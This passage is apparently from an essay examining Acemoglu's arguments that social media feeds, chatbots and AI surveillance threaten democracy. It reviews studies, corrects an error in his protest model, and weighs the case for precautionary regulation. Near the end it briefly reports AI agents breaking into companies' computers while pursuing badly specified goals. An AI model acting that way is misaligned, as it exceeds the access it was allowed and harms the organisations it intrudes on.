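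The proposal also fits poorly with his own model, in which the remedy for unreliable articles is to mix audiences. A feed limited to friends and chosen sources would remove the algorithm's contribution to homophily but not the users' own.

### Whether platforms profit from angering opponents

In the Bloomberg interview, Acemoglu said that algorithms amplify extreme material because it "angers the other side and motivates your side to become even more vocal". If so, people should see a good deal of material they detest. In the misinformation model, however, angering the other side is bad for business, so the platform hides unreliable articles from opponents.

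On X, the evidence favors the view given in the interview. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 715 American users about their personal values in the fall of 2024 and compared their answers with the posts in their feeds. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values, while the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with them.

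Replies appear to be the cause. People mostly liked and reposted what they agreed with, but they often replied to what they disagreed with. Replies were only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), yet they seemed to influence the algorithm strongly. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed that angry replies had led the algorithm to show people more of the kind of posts that angered them. He said the company had recently given much more weight to replies to friends, which cut this material by an order of magnitude. If so, X chose to give up some of the engagement it got from anger.

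Other evidence fits the model better. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* describes four studies with 7,295 people on a simulated platform, where ranking by engagement amplified moral and emotional posts that agreed with the user's own side. Levy's finding that Facebook held back posts from opposing outlets also fits the model. The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues is compatible with both accounts, because a post attacking Republicans can earn engagement by pleasing Democrats or by angering Republicans. Piccardi's team found that the hostile posts in their experiment attracted no more engagement than other political posts, which fits poorly with the account in the interview.

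The difference probably depends on which kind of engagement a platform rewards, since rewarding replies gives it a reason to put opponents together, while rewarding reshares favors keeping them apart. The model predicts separation only for unreliable articles, but none of these studies sorted posts by reliability. X might show Democrats plenty of conservative opinion while keeping the least reliable conservative articles among conservatives.

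The right policy depends on which account is correct. In the model, mixing audiences helps because critics deter people from sharing dubious articles. But if a platform already earns money from the critics, forcing it to mix audiences more would serve its interests, and a chronological feed looks like the better remedy.

### Whether chatbots are different

People increasingly ask chatbots political questions, and chatbots might moderate their views instead of inflaming them as feeds do. These conversations are private, so they lack the reshares and criticism that drive users' behavior in the echo chamber model.

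The most encouraging evidence comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), in which Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 Americans talk with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But the researchers had told the chatbot to argue against the theory, and the persuasion experiments with political candidates show that a chatbot can also argue for a party.

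Left to themselves, people may use chatbots to confirm what they already think. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) found that people who searched for information with a chatbot asked more one-sided questions than people who used ordinary web search, and a chatbot that shared their opinion made this worse. Neither study compared a chatbot with a social media feed. A company that funds its chatbot with advertising would have the same reason as Facebook to keep people engaged, and agreeing with them may be an easy way to do it.

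## Surveillance, protest and the case for regulating early

Acemoglu worries about feeds and chatbots because they can change what citizens believe. His argument about surveillance applies even if nobody's beliefs change, because citizens may know exactly what they want from their government and still be unable to press for it if the government can identify everyone who protests.

The argument draws on Acemoglu's long collaboration with James Robinson, an economist and political scientist. In their account, ruling elites share power mainly because they fear unrest. Their 2000 article on why Western countries extended the vote explains why elites would grant democracy instead of just offering money. Elites can easily break a promise of redistribution once the unrest ends, but they find it harder to take back the right to vote. If AI lets a government find dissenters before they can organize,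 the government has less to fear and less reason to share power. Acemoglu therefore thinks that facial recognition and similar tools could prolong autocratic rule in countries such as China, Russia and Iran.

Acemoglu uses the US civil rights movement to extend the argument to democracies. The United States was a democracy at the federal level while Jim Crow laws in Southern states denied Black Americans their rights. Even federal politicians who opposed those laws did not at first welcome the protests, which they found disruptive. Acemoglu argues that reform of voting, education and discrimination laws would probably have taken longer without civil disobedience.

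### The protest model

In the essay's model, elites announce a policy and citizens then decide whether to protest. The citizens' ideal policy is 0 and the elites' ideal is a higher number, so a higher policy p is better for the elites and worse for citizens. If the protest succeeds, the policy drops to 0, and larger protests are more likely to succeed. Protesting is a greater burden for some citizens than for others, with the burden spread evenly between 0 and 1. A citizen protests if their anger at the policy outweighs this burden plus the punishment they expect.

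The state can detect only a limited share of the population, ψ (psi). If fewer people than that protest, it catches them all. If more do, each protester's chance of being caught is ψ divided by the share protesting, q, so there is safety in numbers. Acemoglu treats AI as an increase in ψ. When q is larger than ψ, the size of the protest satisfies

vp = q + ψΓ/q

where v is how much citizens care about the policy and Γ (gamma) is the punishment. The left side is what a citizen gains by protesting. The right side is the cost to the last person who joins, plus the punishment that person should expect.

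Acemoglu concludes that better detection makes protest respond less to policy, which allows the elites to move policy toward their own ideal. His derivation contains two errors, and both remain in the published handbook chapter. When p rises slightly, the equation above implies that protest grows at the rate v/(1 − ψΓ/q²), but the essay has a plus sign in the denominator. With the correct sign, surveillance makes protest more sensitive to policy, because each new protester reduces the danger to the others, and this reduction is larger when surveillance is stronger. The second error is in the condition for the elites' best policy, where the essay gives their loss from a successful protest as twice their ideal policy minus p. The correct loss is p, the distance from their announced policy to 0.

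Surveillance cannot move the expected policy toward the citizens, although it may not always lead the elites to announce a harsher policy. The expected policy is the announced policy multiplied by the chance that protest fails, and the elites in effect maximize it. At any given policy, surveillance never increases protest and usually reduces it. Each announcement therefore gives the elites at least as high an expected policy as before, so the highest they can achieve cannot fall.

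Suppose that v is 1, the elites' ideal policy is 1, and the chance of success equals the share of citizens who protest. Without surveillance, the elites announce 0.5, half the citizens protest, and the expected policy is 0.25. Now suppose the state can detect up to 10% of citizens and the punishment is 0.4. At a policy of 0.4, a protest by 20% of citizens is just sustainable, since each protester has a 50% chance of being caught. At any lower policy the protest collapses, because each person who drops out raises the risk for those still protesting. The elites announce just under 0.4, nobody protests, and the expected policy is about 0.4.

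The announced policy has become milder, yet citizens are worse off. If detection capacity doubles to 20%, the elites announce about 0.57, about 17% of citizens protest, and the expected policy rises to 0.47. (Both results follow Acemoglu's suggestion of assuming the largest protest when several sizes are possible.) An observer who compared the first case with the second would see calm streets and a government that had apparently compromised. Evidence that surveillance reduces protest therefore supports one step of the argument, but it does not by itself show what citizens have lost.

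### Evidence from China and its exports

The best evidence on that step comes from China. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with records of local government purchases. When unrest in a prefecture (a unit of local government) rose by one standard deviation, its police and other security agencies bought 0.20 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer people, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks.

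Showing that the technology works is harder, because the places that buy it are also the places that expect unrest. To get around part of this problem, Beraja and colleagues identified local weather conditions that made unrest more likely on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. They then tested whether those conditions had less effect in prefectures that already owned more facial recognition technology. An increase of one standard deviation in the technology reduced the effect by about a quarter. Facial recognition combined with cameras reduced it by at least half, while cameras alone made no clear difference.

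The estimate for facial recognition alone is imprecise, and in two of four versions of the analysis it is significant only at the 10% level. Although the weather is random, AI purchases are not, so prefectures with more AI could differ in other ways that discourage protest. Beraja and colleagues checked some of these differences and found that AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no significant effect. This makes it less likely that the result merely reflects well-run local governments. They do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. The study also measures unrest but not concessions, so it doesn't show whether officials became less responsive once they had less to fear.

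The purchases also helped the industry. In the two years after its first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a firm produced about 49% more software, including products for commercial customers, and became three times as likely to start exporting. This fits a broader claim in the essay that demand for harmful uses of AI draws researchers toward them.

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) collected data on 1,636 international deals for facial recognition and related systems between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China, and more so in years of domestic unrest, though they did not buy more of China's other advanced technology in those years. Mature democracies showed no such pattern.

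These purchases coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions but may not have caused it, since a government may dismantle its courts and buy cameras for the same reason. Autocracies were also found to buy more surveillance AI only relative to their purchases of other advanced technology. Strong democracies imported more in absolute terms, averaging 18.2 deals each against 8.5 for the rest. When mature democracies bought surveillance AI from China, the quality of their elections did not decline.

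The political scientist Ben Ansell adds in *Acemoglu on AI, Democracy & Liberty* that if rich autocracies can use their wealth to stay in power, economic growth may no longer make countries more likely to become democratic.

There is much less evidence from democracies. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant? (2026)* reviews earlier work on US immigration authorities' use of facial recognition to search driver's license databases for undocumented immigrants, police trials in the United Kingdom that produced many false matches, and US police's arrest of a Black man after an incorrect match. These cases show that democratic governments have the technology, but not that it has deterred protest. The errors also complicate the model, which assumes that only protesters risk punishment. If a system often identifies the wrong people, those who stay home also risk punishment, which is unjust and weakens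 the deterrent.

Both datasets end by 2021 and mostly concern cameras and faces. In *AI and democracy*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) considers what AI could do with conversations. Near its end, the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants to watch 16 million people, or about one watcher for every 60 people. In Page's comparison, an AI agent assigned to each citizen could do much of this work for a fraction of the cost. The older evidence may therefore understate the danger, but nobody has yet measured how such a system would affect dissent.

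### What could limit the harm

A government that frightens people into silence also loses information. Officials learn from protests which policies people hate and which local administrators are corrupt. Beraja and colleagues cite Peter Lorentzen's argument that media reports of local unrest help China's central government find out what local officials would rather hide. The more people fear a ruler, the less the ruler knows about what they think, a problem the political economist Ronald Wintrobe called the dictator's dilemma. AI could ease the dilemma by picking up complaints made in private. But once people know they are being monitored, they have reason to censor themselves in private too. Rulers' need for information gives them a motive to tolerate some complaints, especially about local officials, but much less reason to tolerate an organized opposition.

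AI and other digital technology can also strengthen citizens. Page describes an experiment with about 3,000 people in which using AI to investigate political questions made them more accurate and better at telling true information from false, but an ordinary internet search helped about as much. In Brazil, activists have used a program called Rosie since 2016 to flag suspicious expense claims by members of parliament. Research cited in *AI-tocracy* found that social media and mobile communications had helped protest movements grow.

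Still, checking an official's expenses does not replace the power to remove the official. Such checks help most where voters, courts or protesters can act on what they learn, and surveillance threatens people's ability to protest. Acemoglu accepts that researchers could build tools that protect privacy or empower citizens, but he points out that governments and companies can usually pay more for tools that do the opposite.

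The strongest objection to Acemoglu's argument, in countries with independent courts and real elections, is that the law limits government surveillance. In 1958, the US Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not force the NAACP, a civil rights organization, to hand over the names of its members. The ruling protected the kind of movement Acemoglu has in mind. Facial recognition weakens that protection because police could compile a similar list from footage of a march without asking the organization.

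According to *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb (2026)*, Detroit's police signed a facial recognition contract in 2017 without public input or council approval. Residents organized for years, many of them concerned about the technology's use against Black people, and in 2021 the council passed an ordinance that requires community input before the city acquires surveillance technology. Administrative exceptions in such laws can still leave officials considerable discretion. But residents won a binding rule four years after the police signed the contract, which counts against the idea that surveillance quickly prevents people from challenging it.

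### Automation and workers' leverage

Strikes and slowdowns are another way for people to pressure elites. Acemoglu argues that owners of capital make political concessions partly because they need their workers' cooperation, and that automation reduces this need.

Suppose workers and machines together produce 1 unit of output, and workers must receive 0.45 to keep cooperating. If they stop cooperating, their productivity falls by 90%. When machines do 60% of the tasks, the owners keep 0.55 if they pay workers the 0.45 and only about 0.24, after wages, if they refuse. If machines do 90% of the tasks and output is otherwise unchanged, refusing leaves the owners with about 0.71. In the essay's model, automation that greatly raises output can make cooperation more valuable for a while, but beyond some point the owners do better without the workers' cooperation.

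The mechanism remains theoretical, and it leaves out the vote, which workers keep even when employers no longer need them. But it could make surveillance more dangerous, because governments also depend on workers. The Stasi needed hundreds of thousands of people to cooperate in watching their neighbors, and some of them could refuse or do the job badly. A state that automates this work removes that check, and one with AI-powered weapons might also depend less on soldiers who could refuse to fire on a crowd.

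### Regulating before the harm appears

Acemoglu argues for regulating AI early because it could weaken democracy's ability to correct its mistakes. Governments usually regulate a technology after its harms become clear. If AI has weakened democratic politics by then, the people who benefit from its misuse may face too little scrutiny for anyone to stop them. He therefore proposes a "precautionary regulatory principle" under which governments would slow the use of AI in areas where large-scale adoption would make later correction politically or socially harder. He considers political discourse and democratic politics prime candidates, so the principle would cover social media as well as surveillance.

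*AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* gives another reason why delaying regulation could be harmful. The concentration of capital in AI has increased the technology sector's interest in regulatory capture, or gaining influence over the officials meant to regulate it. A company that would accept a rule while its product is small may have the money and motive to defeat it once the product has grown.

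The principle is hardest to apply in China, where the evidence of harm is strongest, because the government that would have to limit surveillance is the one buying the technology. The principle seems most useful in weak democracies. Their governments may turn to surveillance during unrest, when they will be least willing to restrain themselves, so any limits need to be in place beforehand. Democracies that export the technology could also restrict sales, although buyers might then turn to China. Acemoglu acknowledges that regulation needs an international dimension and may require new institutions. Waiting looks less dangerous in mature democracies, given the Detroit ordinance and the findings on elections.

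Acting early has drawbacks too. Acemoglu warns that governments and powerful interests have often blocked new technologies, with disastrous results for growth. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) raises a similar objection, though about autonomous AI systems rather than surveillance or social media. Acemoglu had argued that AI agents involved in recent security breaches were distorted rather than superintelligent, because they were pursuing badly specified goals. Gans describes Acemoglu's remedy as confining AI to safe domains and treating it more like a dangerous pathogen than an everyday tool.

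Gans replies that such walls would stop people from discovering what AI is good for and would leave experimentation to a few. He argues that most people would never have used AI under that approach, and start-ups would have had no chance. He says he is biased, since he has an AI start-up. He would rather deal with AI's faults after they appear, and he is optimistic because societies have learned to live with people "with all their distortions".

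That comparison works best for faults that somebody notices. When an AI agent breaks into a company's computers, the company has every reason to complain, and courts and regulators can respond. Successful surveillance is much harder to notice because its main effect is to prevent protests. Societies also manage people's faults through courts, elections and a free press, the institutions that Acemoglu fears AI will weaken. Gans's objection that precaution means giving up benefits is stronger. General restrictions on AI would have blocked many of the uses that help citizens, while a limit on police use of facial recognition would prevent very little experimentation by the public. The principle is easier to defend when it targets particular uses, although a ban on algorithmic feeds would still affect many people who like them.

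Acemoglu does not want to leave it to experts to decide which uses of AI to restrict. In the same exchange, he argues that if AI is even half as important as people say, democratic institutions should decide its direction. He lists the arguments for relying on experts: polarization has damaged democratic decision-making, most citizens do not understand AI well enough, competition will discipline the companies, and their leaders are ethical enough to trust. He does not find them convincing, and answers the first by saying that societies can overcome polarization and that big decisions sometimes bring them together. Gans agrees with him on one point, that the people who train AI build their own preferences into it and the public may not always notice.

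Acemoglu's two positions are in tension. Precaution means acting on harms that most voters have not yet seen, which usually gives experts more influence. If social media has already distorted voters' beliefs, as he fears, their judgment about regulating it may suffer too. Detroit's ordinance partly reconciles the two positions by requiring public input before the city acquires the technology, without requiring proof of harm. A similar rule for social media would be harder to design, because a platform can change its algorithm for millions of users without any public body having to buy or approve it.
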